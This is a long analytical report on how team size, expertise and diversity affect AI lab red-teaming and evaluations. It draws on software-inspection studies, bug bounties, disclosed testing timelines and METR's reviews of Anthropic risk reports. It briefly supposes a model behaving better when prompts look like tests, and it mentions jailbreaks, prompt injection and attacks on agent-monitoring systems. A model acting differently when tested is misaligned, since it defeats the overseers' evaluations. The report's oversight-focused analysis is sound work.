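Three people working slowly found about as much as four people working fast. Adding a fourth person doubled what a fast team found but raised what a slow team found by less than a third. Other studies that Panko cites also found that inspectors missed more errors when they worked faster. In one, errors found fell from 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour to 0.8% at 750. A lab that keeps all its reviewers but gives them half the time before each release could therefore miss as many faults as one that dismisses some of them.

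*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports the best test of team size, which covered 88 inspections over 18 months as developers at Lucent Technologies wrote a compiler. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team from a pool of 11 experienced developers, and some pieces of code went to two teams. The number of reviewers had no significant effect on the rate at which teams found defects, but inspections with more reviewers took significantly more working hours. Partway through, the researchers stopped giving code to only one team with one reviewer because they judged those inspections ineffective, so the result is better evidence against going from two reviewers to four than against going from one to two.

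Four reviewers did no better than two, which is odd because Porter and colleagues also report that inspectors often found completely different defects, which is why they gave up on capture-recapture. If reviewers find different defects, adding more of them should turn up more. The lack of overlap may be partly due to small numbers. If a piece of code has five defects and two reviewers each have a 30% chance of finding any one of them, there is a 62% chance that they find none in common, even though both are equally likely to find each defect. The researchers also could not know how many defects each piece of code contained, so they compared defects found per thousand lines, and differences in the code could have hidden a modest gain. People in larger teams may also have prepared less carefully because they expected others to catch what they missed.

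*Simulation-based Risk Reduction for Planning Inspections* (Neu, Hanne and colleagues, 2002) modelled a software project on a computer, with inspection teams of one to ten people. Two to four inspectors gave the best combination of total effort and project length, and the number of defects found hardly rose beyond seven inspectors. But in the simulation, testing after the inspection always continued until the software reached the same quality, so defects that the inspectors missed added testing time but never reached a customer. An AI lab can't count on a later stage to catch what its red team misses, so the best team size for a lab is probably larger than the simulation suggests, at least for dangerous faults.

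Who does the reviewing seems to matter more than how a company organises it. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study by Porter and others, which found that reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found and that varying the process made a negligible difference. For a lab with money for one more post, this is an argument for waiting for a good specialist instead of hiring the first available generalist.

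Krutauz and colleagues studied post-release defects in two large software projects, Qt and Google Chrome. They found that measures of code review, including the number of reviewers and how long they discussed a change, added almost nothing to what the size and history of the code already explained. For one version of Qt, a statistical model explained 62% of the variation in defects with the review measures and 61% without them. Review may still help, because developers probably look harder at code that has caused trouble before, and such code goes on to have more defects, which would hide any benefit from the extra attention.

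### Why bug bounties look different

Extra people appear to add much more in a bug bounty, where an organisation pays outsiders for the security flaws they find. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on the HackerOne website. They found that the number of bugs grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many bugs found. Each researcher found only a limited number in any one programme, and further finds quickly became less likely. They conclude that security researchers are complements rather than substitutes, because each brings a different mix of skills and ways of thinking.

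The 1.10 figure probably overstates what a programme would gain by recruiting more people. Companies with more software have more bugs to find and may also attract more researchers, so company size could explain part of the pattern. The data also cover only rewards paid, so people who searched and found nothing would be missing. If every researcher in the data has found at least one bug, the number of bugs is bound to rise with the number of researchers. The study is good evidence that large crowds keep finding new bugs, but weaker evidence that the hundredth person contributes as much as the first.

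Even so, bug bounties don't level off after four people, as inspections seem to. One reason is that bounty hunters have much more to search. An inspection team might read 300 lines of code, and each member might find a third of the defects. A bounty hunter faces a whole website or product and might find half a percent of its bugs. With *p* = 0.005, ten people find 4.9% of the bugs and 20 people find 9.5%, almost twice as many. Under the formula, the total grows nearly in proportion to the number of people while the group has found only a small share of the bugs, and more slowly after that.

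The other reason is variety. Suppose a model has 25 faults in each of four fields, such as cybersecurity, biology, manipulation and the use of software tools. A specialist finds 60% of the faults in their own field and 20% of those in each other field, or 30 in total. The table compares a team with only one kind of specialist to a team that covers as many fields as it can.

| Reviewers | Faults found, all from one field | Faults found, from different fields |
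|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 48 | 52 |
| 4 | 69 | 80 |
| 8 | 87 | 96 |

All these specialists are equally good, but four from different fields find 11 more faults than four from the same field. The mixed team also finds slightly more than the 76 faults the basic formula gives, because each member is strong where the others are weak. With eight reviewers, the uniform team misses 13 faults and the mixed team misses four. Similar reviewers run out of new faults to find sooner, which fits the Lucent experiment, where all the reviewers were developers with similar backgrounds. Bounty hunters are self-selected from all over the world, so they are likely to be more varied.

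Headcount limits breadth most directly by limiting how many specialities a team can include. A red team of two has only two people's specialities, however well its manager chooses the members. A team of 20 can cover many more, but it gains little from its size if the lab hired all 20 from the same few computer science departments.

A lab can get some of the benefit of new people without adding staff. In the bounty programmes, weekly finds tended to fall after launch, at a rate that would leave the sixteenth week with about a third as many as the first. Maillart and colleagues recommend that programmes focus on recruiting new participants rather than on keeping those who have already done well. A lab could do the equivalent by moving its red-teamers to a different risk every few months, although a lab with only one virologist would have to weigh the fresh view against the lost expertise.

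### Evidence from research

Reviewers of scientific papers seem to do about as well as code inspectors. In a trial at the medical journal BMJ, Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to the journal's reviewers. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Training some of them between papers had only a small effect. If each reviewer independently found 30% of the major errors, two would together miss about half and three would miss more than a third. The real share missed is probably larger, since reviewers in the same field tend to have learned the same methods and so to miss the same errors.

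Reviewing research is closer to an AI lab's work than reviewing code is, because the reviewers had to judge whether evidence supported a conclusion. Someone reviewing the claim that a model is safe to release does much the same. The trial suggests that one reviewer is far too few for such a claim, and that a short course won't make up for the lack of a second reviewer.

Retraction rates for research teams of different sizes are a much weaker guide. Each extra author can catch errors but can also make them, and co-authors often work on separate parts of a project without checking each other's. A journal retracts a paper only after someone has noticed a problem and pursued it, which is more likely for a prominent paper. A difference in retraction rates between large and small teams could therefore reflect how closely their papers were read rather than how many errors they contained, and it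 wouldn't show how many people at a lab should check one piece of work.

### From lines of code to behaviour

Some of a lab's oversight work closely resembles code inspection. The program that scores an evaluation is code, and a safety case is a document that several people can read in full. It seems reasonable to start with two to four careful reviewers for each, preferably with different expertise, and to add more when a mistake would have serious consequences.

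Red-teaming is more like a bug bounty than a code inspection. A model will respond to any text it is given, so nobody can check everything it might do, and one tester will find only a small share of its faults. A red team is therefore likely to keep finding new faults at sizes where a code inspection team would have stopped. The early levelling-off in the software experiments is not a good reason to keep a red team small.

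A defect in a line of code is there every time someone reads it, but a model's behaviour also depends on chance, and it may misbehave only once in 10,000 responses. To have a 95% chance of seeing that behaviour, a lab has to examine about 30,000 responses. At one minute each, this would take 500 hours, nearly twice the 267 hours that the invented lab's red-teamers and evaluators together have for each combination. For rare behaviour, the number of responses the lab can generate and screen automatically matters more than whether it has four reviewers or eight.

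Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a fault, which is already a problem with code. In the Lucent experiment, only 18% of the issues that teams recorded were true defects, while 60% concerned readability or coding style and 22% needed no change. The problem is likely to be worse with behaviour. Anthropic's three chemistry experts, for example, could not agree on whether a model's help was useful at all. Such disagreement particularly affects capture-recapture estimates. One red-teamer might report that a model flatters users and another that it agrees with false claims about medicine. If both reports reflect one tendency, counting them as separate faults instead of a shared find will make the lab overestimate how many faults remain. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as the same fault before comparing the lists.

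Reviewers' shared blind spots could be larger for models than for code, because a model can respond to how it is tested. If it behaves better whenever a prompt looks like a test, everyone who writes such prompts will miss the same bad behaviour, and their lists of faults may overlap so much that the search looks complete.

The most direct way for a lab to learn its own detection rate is to test its reviewers on faults it already knows about. Software researchers have done this with both invented and real mistakes. Takamatsu and colleagues describe two experiments in which professionals inspected documents containing 15 to 29 known defects, which the original authors or later testers had found and the researchers had put back. A lab could do something similar by giving an old model, with faults discovered after release, to recently hired red-teamers who had not heard about those faults. They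 would work separately, and the lab would compare their lists with the known one. If one newcomer found ten of 40 known faults and a second found ten that included eight of the same ones, each would have a detection rate of 25%. Together they would have found only 12 faults, while two reviewers whose findings were independent would find between 17 and 18 on average. The lab would then have good reason to look for a different kind of reviewer before hiring a third like them.

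## Spreading a red team across the things to be tested

A red team finds faults only where its members look, so a lab has to decide how to divide their time. It can plan this with a coverage grid. The lab lists the kinds of harm, languages, product settings and types of user that matter to it, then crosses the lists so that each cell is one combination to test, such as election disinformation in Hindi through a browser agent.

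### How quickly the grid grows

The invented lab's red-teamers and evaluators shared 40 broad combinations. Suppose the lab draws up a finer grid for the red team alone. It divides its four risks into 12 harms and tests each in ten languages and in four of its five settings, leaving the fifth to the evaluators. That makes 480 cells. The 20 red-teamers have 5,333 hours per release, or about 11 hours per cell, and a team half that size would have less than six. If the lab also distinguished ordinary adults, teenagers and people with harmful intentions, it would have 1,440 cells, and the full team would have less than four hours for each.

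Real grids can be nearly as large. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 224 cells, which covered harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, both with the instructions it uses in its Claude.ai app and without them, as developers who build on the model would encounter it. About one response in 210 failed the test with the app's instructions, and about one in 19 failed without them. A lab that tested only the app would have greatly underestimated how often the model fails without those instructions.

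An average across all the areas tested can hide a poor result in one of them. Without the app's instructions, Fable 5.1's share of harmless responses was 1.67 percentage points lower than Claude Opus 5's, and Anthropic traced most of the gap to requests about illegal drugs. If every policy area had the same number of requests, Fable 5.1's share for illegal drugs must have been at least 13 points lower than Opus 5's.

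Agents, which use other software on a person's behalf, make the list of settings to test far longer. *X-AgentRed* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system for personal agents, maps 914 tools and 29,367 one-way links between them. If the invented lab's red team spent all its hours on those links, it would have about 11 minutes for each.

The list of harms needs as much thought as the number of cells, because nobody assigns hours to a harm that isn't listed. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that red-teaming inherited its outlook from military and security exercises and often neglects harms that involve no attacker, such as a model treating a dialect as inferior or leaving out non-Western knowledge. Tests based on a list can also become less useful over time. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teamers, reports that the people who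 build a model's defences often strengthened them against the listed categories in advance, so tests of those categories achieved less. One participant's team had instructions to find new strategies and not reuse old ones.

### Thin coverage or deep work

When all cells are alike, spreading red-teamers thinly finds more faults than concentrating them on fewer cells. Suppose each red-teamer who spends 11 hours on a cell independently finds 30% of its faults. If the invented lab gives every cell 11 hours, it finds 30% of all faults. If it instead gives 120 cells 44 hours each, split equally among four red-teamers, it finds 76% of the faults in those cells, but only 19% of the total if faults are evenly spread.

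But faults in some cells can do far more harm than faults in others. Suppose the 48 most severe cells account for half the harm that all the faults could cause. With thin coverage, the lab still finds faults responsible for 30% of the harm. If it instead spends 44 hours on each of those 48 cells and uses the remaining time to spend 11 hours on each of two-thirds of the other cells, the figure rises to 48%.

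Testing in depth also wastes less time on preparation. *Organization Matters* describes four steps in a typical exercise: forming a hypothesis about a risk, designing a test, running it and proposing a fix. If everything except running the test takes four hours per cell, the invented lab's full team has about seven hours of testing in each of its 480 cells, and a team half the size has about an hour and a half. Halving the staff would then cut testing time by nearly 80%. The loss would be smaller in practice, since someone who tests the same harm in several settings can reuse much of the preparation. Technical problems also take time. In the expert exercises for Anthropic's version 5.2, teams reported significant operational problems, some with the product and its tools, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes.

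The best argument for thin coverage is that a lab may be wrong about which cells are dangerous. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. A lab that tested only where the previous model was weak could have missed such a decline.

One reasonable compromise is to rank the cells by severity and give every cell at least some time. The lab could judge severity by how much damage a fault could do, how many people it could affect and how hard the damage would be to undo.

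| Invented lab, 20 red-teamers | Cells | Hours per cell | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 48 | 44 | 2,112 |
| Middle | 144 | 12 | 1,728 |
| Least severe | 288 | 3 | 864 |
| Held back | – | – | 629 |
| Total | 480 | – | 5,333 |

The red team can use the hours held back to follow up surprises and to test without an assigned cell. *X-AgentRed* leaves even more to chance, with random sampling supplying at least half of each batch of 50 test scenarios. Up to a quarter of the batch goes to adding variety and up to a quarter to refinement.

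With ten red-teamers, the lab could still give the 48 most severe cells 44 hours each, but it would have only about an hour and a quarter for each of the others and no hours in reserve. An outsider who looked only at the most severe cells would see no difference between the two teams.

A smaller team can recover some breadth by testing pairs instead of every full combination. The lab tests each of the 12 harms once in each of the ten languages, which takes 120 cells, and rotates the four settings so that every harm and every language also appears in every setting. With a suitable rotation, the three types of user fit into the same 120 cells. The full team then has 44 hours per cell. Half the team has 22, which is still twice what the full team had when it covered every combination. This plan should reach a fault that appears whenever the model discusses drugs in Korean, whatever the setting.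 But if a fault needs one particular harm, language and setting together, there is only a one-in-four chance that the plan tests its cell. The lab can reduce this risk by adding back any of the 48 most severe cells that the rotation leaves out. Even if it added back all 48, the full team would have about 32 hours per cell.

Two labs could also each report 11 hours on a cell but have done quite different work, depending on what they asked testers to do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from an open request for any harmful behaviour to a single named risk such as cybersecurity. Some instructions didn't define harm, while others set out criteria for many categories.

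### What labs disclose

Most of the published figures on hours and access are for outside testers, although Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house. One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on the model's cyber safeguards and sent over 6,500 requests, or roughly one every 40 seconds, so software probably sent many of them. Another, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts, some automated. At 11 hours per cell, 74 hours would cover fewer than seven of the invented lab's 480 cells, but it is a substantial effort for one risk.

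OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming firms worked for more than a month from 3 June, before publication on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, also reports work by four firms, but its account of their testing gives no hours, days or number of people. It puts one part of the automated red-teaming at 200,000 GPU hours, so an assessor can learn more about the machine effort than about the human effort.

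*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, has the most detailed list of access times, compiled from system cards and METR's reports with the help of an AI model. Every row in the table below comes from that list except the last, which is from OpenAI.

| Model and release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
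| GPT-5, August 2025 | Microsoft, over 70 experts | Several weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private firms | Over a month |

The rows mix red-teaming with evaluations, and many labs disclose no duration, so the table can't show whether access is getting longer or shorter. Microsoft is also a large investor in OpenAI, which makes its team less independent than the others. Still, most of these periods are well short of the 20 business days that the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Even a week of access may include little red-teaming. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had access to Opus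 4.5 for one week and spent at least two or three days of it on red-teaming.

Information about testers' fields of expertise is easier to find than information about their hours, at least for dangerous subjects. Anthropic used specialists in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence. Labs vary in how much detail they give, however. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that one lab reported expert-designed tests but gave minimal details and no quantitative results. The same institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing and comparatively broad risk assessment, and Anthropic with solid evaluations of scheming and of how well models do research on their own. These judgements help compare what the labs examine, but not how many people do the work.

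### Complaints about short testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days with new OpenAI models. The report drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They described fewer resources as well as less time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

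METR had longer to test o3 and o4-mini, 15 days according to OpenAI's system card and three weeks according to METR. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. The reports of short and long access may both be right, since a lab can give one group three weeks and another only a few days. An assessor should therefore ask how long each group had access, not just the group that had the most time.

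OpenAI has since called the safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 "more intensive than for any earlier release". It argued that firms which return for each launch don't start from scratch, because they already know its policies and safeguards. That is a fair point, so ten days from an experienced firm may be worth more than 20 from a new one. But testers who build on their old techniques may keep testing the same cells.

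Anthropic gave the UK institute a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its release in September 2025, and described the arrangements with outside testers as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". Apollo Research received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before release and declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments would have taken significant time. A larger staff at Apollo might have helped only a little, since many of the steps must be done in sequence.

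### Gaps that more of the same staff can't fill

Suppose the invented lab's 20 red-teamers speak six of the ten languages between them. The other four languages account for 192 cells, or 40% of the grid. Hiring 20 more people who speak only the same six languages would leave all of those cells empty. Translation software lets a tester send a prompt in Amharic, but the tester may not recognise a slur or a false rumour about a local election in the answer.

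At ten hours per harm, a speaker of each missing language could test all 12 harms, each in one setting, in 120 hours. Six releases a year would take 720 hours per speaker, less than half of a full-time post, so the lab doesn't necessarily need four new employees. Outside specialists make most sense for work like this, which is regular but not full-time.

Biology has a similar problem, and a tester without the expertise may also not know what to ask. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had its STEM Fellows try some of the red-teaming that it normally gives to specialists. The fellows found that they needed their subject knowledge to frame questions that drew out useful information. Raters judged the fellows' plans only marginally feasible, while the specialists rated most of the scenarios from their own sessions as largely feasible. The comparison is rough because different people did the rating, but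 it suggests that expertise matters, as do the errors that only specialists caught in the crop-disease exercise.

OpenAI uses outside biologists slightly differently, in what it calls expert probing. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel worked through its own scenarios with a version of the model that did not refuse, and scored how much the model would help an expert and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red-teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, so the panel's hours do not add to the coverage of safeguards.

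OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they find, but they sign confidentiality agreements and need its approval before they publish. These terms help keep dangerous information from spreading, but the public may not hear about it when an assessor disagrees with OpenAI. Someone judging coverage should ask to see the assessors' original reports.

Even good outside testers can miss faults that others find. The four firms that tested GPT-6 Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI, which could use internal safeguard policies and the model's reasoning in its own searches, found further jailbreaks and acted on them, though these may not have met the same criteria. With GPT-5.6, the UK institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific ones the institute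 reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. When testers find something new in every round, the cell needs more time, regardless of the plan.

Public bounty schemes are better suited to faults that many people can look for safely and that the lab can confirm quickly. The study of HackerOne programmes found that such schemes gain a lot from new participants. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic listed a live bug bounty across its products for prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file redirects an agent. Attacks found by the public can also be reused to test several later models. OpenAI, for example, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from contests that the security company Gray Swan ran earlier in 2026.

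A bounty won't cover the grid evenly, because participants choose where to search. Most will search where they expect the best pay for their time, so a lab that wants tests in Amharic may have to offer more. A fully public scheme is also a poor choice for testing biological weapons risks, since a good report could contain dangerous information. Staff also have to check the reports. If the invented lab received 400 reports and spent half an hour on each, checking them would take 200 hours, as much as it planned to spend on 18 cells under thin coverage.

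### Signs of poor coverage

When most of the faults a red team finds come from the same few cells, either the model is unusually weak there or the team has spent most of its time there. Suppose the invented lab's red team reports 60 faults, of which 45 are in 12 cells. If those cells took three-quarters of the hours, the pattern reflects where people looked and is weak evidence about the model. If they took only a tenth, the model probably is weak there. The lab can tell these cases apart only if it records hours for every cell, including those where nobody found anything. Without that record, a cell that a virologist searched for a week without finding a fault looks the same as one that nobody tested.

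A drop in the number of problems found can also be misleading. If developers block the exact prompts that a red team reported, the team will find less when it repeats them, even if the underlying fault is still there. A lab can check for this by giving the cell to someone who hasn't seen the earlier reports.

Users will always find some faults within days of release because there are so many users. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 responses, a tester who sees 6,500 responses has slightly less than an even chance of seeing it happen. In a product that gives a million responses a day, it would happen about 100 times on the first day. Coverage is therefore best judged by where on the grid users find faults.

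Suppose users of the invented lab's model report 30 faults in the first week. If 20 are in cells the red team spent no hours on, the team was spread too narrowly or was too small for the grid. If the 20 are in cells that got 44 hours each, the testers probably share a blind spot. Faults that fit no cell suggest that the lists are incomplete, and the lab can start to fix that by adding a harm, a setting or a type of user before it hires anyone.

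## Keeping evaluations varied when few people design and judge them

An evaluation can reveal only what its designers thought to test. If everyone who writes a lab's tests assumes that a dangerous model would be recognizable by its excellent code, the lab will learn little more from a hundred coding tests than from ten. Breadth therefore depends less on the number of tests than on whether people with different ideas about what could go wrong designed them and judged the results.

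Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. METR (2026) also used a questionnaire, an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff and a few tests of its own, including one in which a model does open-ended research and writes a report. METR probably learned more from those few additions than it would have from another 212 benchmarks, because benchmarks mostly consist of well-defined tasks and a lot of research isn't well defined.

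### Two groups instead of one

Suppose the invented lab splits its 20 evaluators into two groups of ten, and each group finds 40% of a model's faults. If the groups miss faults independently, the detection formula gives 64% for the two together. If they find exactly the same faults, the total stays at 40%, and the second group adds only some confidence that the faults are real. Most pairs would fall somewhere in between. For example, if each group finds 40 out of 100 faults and 28 of those are the same, together they find 52%.

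Splitting a team doesn't add hours. By the same formula, 20 evaluators who all missed faults independently would also find 64% as a single group. Splitting helps if working together makes people think alike, perhaps because everyone adapts the first good test a colleague wrote. If one group of 20 would find only 50% for this reason, two separate groups that each found 40 of 100 faults would do better as long as they had fewer than 30 in common.

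Separate groups also duplicate some work. If each spends 300 hours per release building test software that a single group could have built once, the lab loses 300 of its evaluators' 5,333 hours, or about 6%. That loss is worth accepting for a serious risk, such as help with biological weapons, but probably not for a minor one.

Two groups evaluating the same risk should write their tests, and decide which scores would worry them, without seeing each other's work. They should also use different methods. For example, one group might give the model research tasks that a program scores, while the other times staff doing real work with and without the model. Asking a model to write the second set of tests takes less staff time, but the model may share many of the evaluators' assumptions. A lab with only four evaluators can't run two groups for every risk, but two of them can separately write down,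 before a test, what result would change their minds.

### Many teams with the same data

Social scientists have measured how much an answer can depend on who does the analysis. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin (*Many Analysts, One Data Set*, 2018). Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to nearly three times the odds. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences.

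Anyone who had hired only one of these teams would have received a competent answer, with no sign that another competent team would have disagreed. Two teams picked at random would have had a 44% chance of disagreeing, and three teams a 67% chance.

Other fields have similar results. In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) had 70 teams test nine hypotheses on the same brain scans, and no two teams analysed the scans in the same way. In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the teams' statistical models showed a significant reduction and about a sixth showed a significant increase. All the decisions that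 Breznau and colleagues could identify in the teams' work explained less than 5% of the variation in the results.

These questions concerned fairly subtle effects, and teams would probably agree more about whether a model can break into a particular computer. But labs also have to answer vaguer questions, such as whether a model could soon do a junior researcher's job. The teams in each study also shared one set of data, so an error in it could have misled all of them. A lab that wants independent answers needs to vary the evidence as well as the analysts.

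### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, shows what can happen when there is too little varied evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month examined, among other things, whether the model could automate research and development, which might drastically speed up AI progress or upset the balance of power between countries. The report rated the risk of catastrophe very low because the model was not close to automating such work, and it cited five sources of evidence.

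| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a software test | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
| First internal suite of AI research tasks | At or near saturation on most tasks |
| Second internal suite of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613, above the limit of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold |
| Tracking the pace of improvement | Roughly steady, with low confidence |

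An evaluation is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates safe from dangerous ability. The second suite had a similar problem. A score below 0.6 would have been evidence that the model could not match an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.013 above that limit. The suite's designer had set the limit by judgement. If another evaluator had independently chosen 0.5 or 0.7, Anthropic would have learned how little a difference of 0.013 meant.

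Usable tests were already scarce about three months earlier, with the previous model, Opus 4.5. In a post on the forum LessWrong, wunan quoted the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who had noticed that all of Anthropic's evaluations of AI research were close to saturation with that model.

The conclusion therefore rested mainly on the survey. Anthropic asked the 16 staff whether better tools and supporting software could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five people first chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly gave the lowest answer.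 Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected to counting a missing answer as a no.

The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would both have chosen it. The survey therefore can't show that most of the staff thought the risk was very low.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of people using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report's evidence.

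### What more staff would have fixed

METR rated the problems it found by how much doubt they cast on the report's claims. Most of the problems had little to do with headcount.

| Problem | METR's rating | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Only 16 responses | Minor | More respondents |
| Lowest option covered every chance under 50% | Significant | Finer options, such as "under 1%" |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Experiments and other data |
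| Only people who gave higher answers got a follow-up | Minor | The same follow-up for everyone |
| Title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | Neutral wording |
| A missing answer counted as a no | Significant | Someone else to check the summary |
| Argument considered only full automation | Significant | A question about partial automation too |
| No explicit case for treating AI research as an early sign for other fields | Significant | Specialists in those fields |

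A larger survey would have given a better picture of staff opinion. If the 16 people had been a random sample of the technical staff and all had answered no, up to 17% of the staff might still have answered yes, at the 95% confidence level. With 160 respondents, the upper limit would have been below 2%. But all 160 could have answered no while believing there was a 45% chance that the correct answer was yes.

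The selective follow-up is one problem that would take little time to fix. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the higher answers could correct mistakes in only one direction. If two of the other 11 had misread the question and chosen the lowest option, nobody would have found out. At the invented lab, interviewing all 16 people for an hour each would take 32 staff hours, including the interviewer's time, or 0.6% of the evaluators' hours for a release.

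A larger survey would also leave in place any blind spot that the staff share. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) notes that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than field experiments. This error would make Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. The wording of Anthropic's survey could have made it look less capable, and the answers don't show which effect was larger. Surveys are most useful alongside other evidence, but METR still recommends them because they are cheap and broad, and because their blind spots differ from those of benchmarks and experiments.

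More staff would have helped most with writing harder tests. This work is slow, and models can quickly become too capable for the tests to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. If the invented lab needed 80 hours to write and check each task, 38 new ones would take 3,040 hours, more than half of its evaluators' time for a release. A lab with half as many evaluators could not do this in one release cycle and have time left for other work.

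### What changed by November

Anthropic's next report, published in August 2026, covered the period up to mid-July and rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) detected noticeably less conviction than before, since the best task-based evaluations were saturated. The August report also disclosed that the classifiers guarding against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that Anthropic did not notice for 11 months. Further tests of the model's knowledge of biology could not have revealed this gap, because the fault was in the safeguards.

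After METR criticised the February argument for overlooking that research could become much faster well before AI fully automated it, Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its own research. Its public report described a significant speed-up but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less definite. The central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

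In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have reached that view from the public report alone.

METR published a longer study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Different analyses of the benchmark scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including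 other developers' models gave 1.4. By trying several reasonable methods, one team found the kind of spread that the many-analyst studies found between teams. A small evaluation group can do the same if it reports all its results and not just the one it prefers.

The new evidence changed minds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

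METR's assessment took the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time staff. They worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. For its review of the February report, METR had mainly had documents and correspondence. The difference between the two seems to come more from the wider range of evidence than from the number of reviewers. Testing remains difficult, however. Later that month, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

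### Borrowing people from outside

An external evaluator brings people who did not design the lab's tests and whose careers don't depend on the model's release. Even a few of them can find problems the lab missed. On its updates page, METR describes two exercises in which one or two outsiders spent three weeks attacking a lab's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In both, they found vulnerabilities the lab hadn't known about.

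| METR's work in 2026 | People | Time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of February section on automated research | A small team | Nine weeks to publication | Report, extra documents, written answers |
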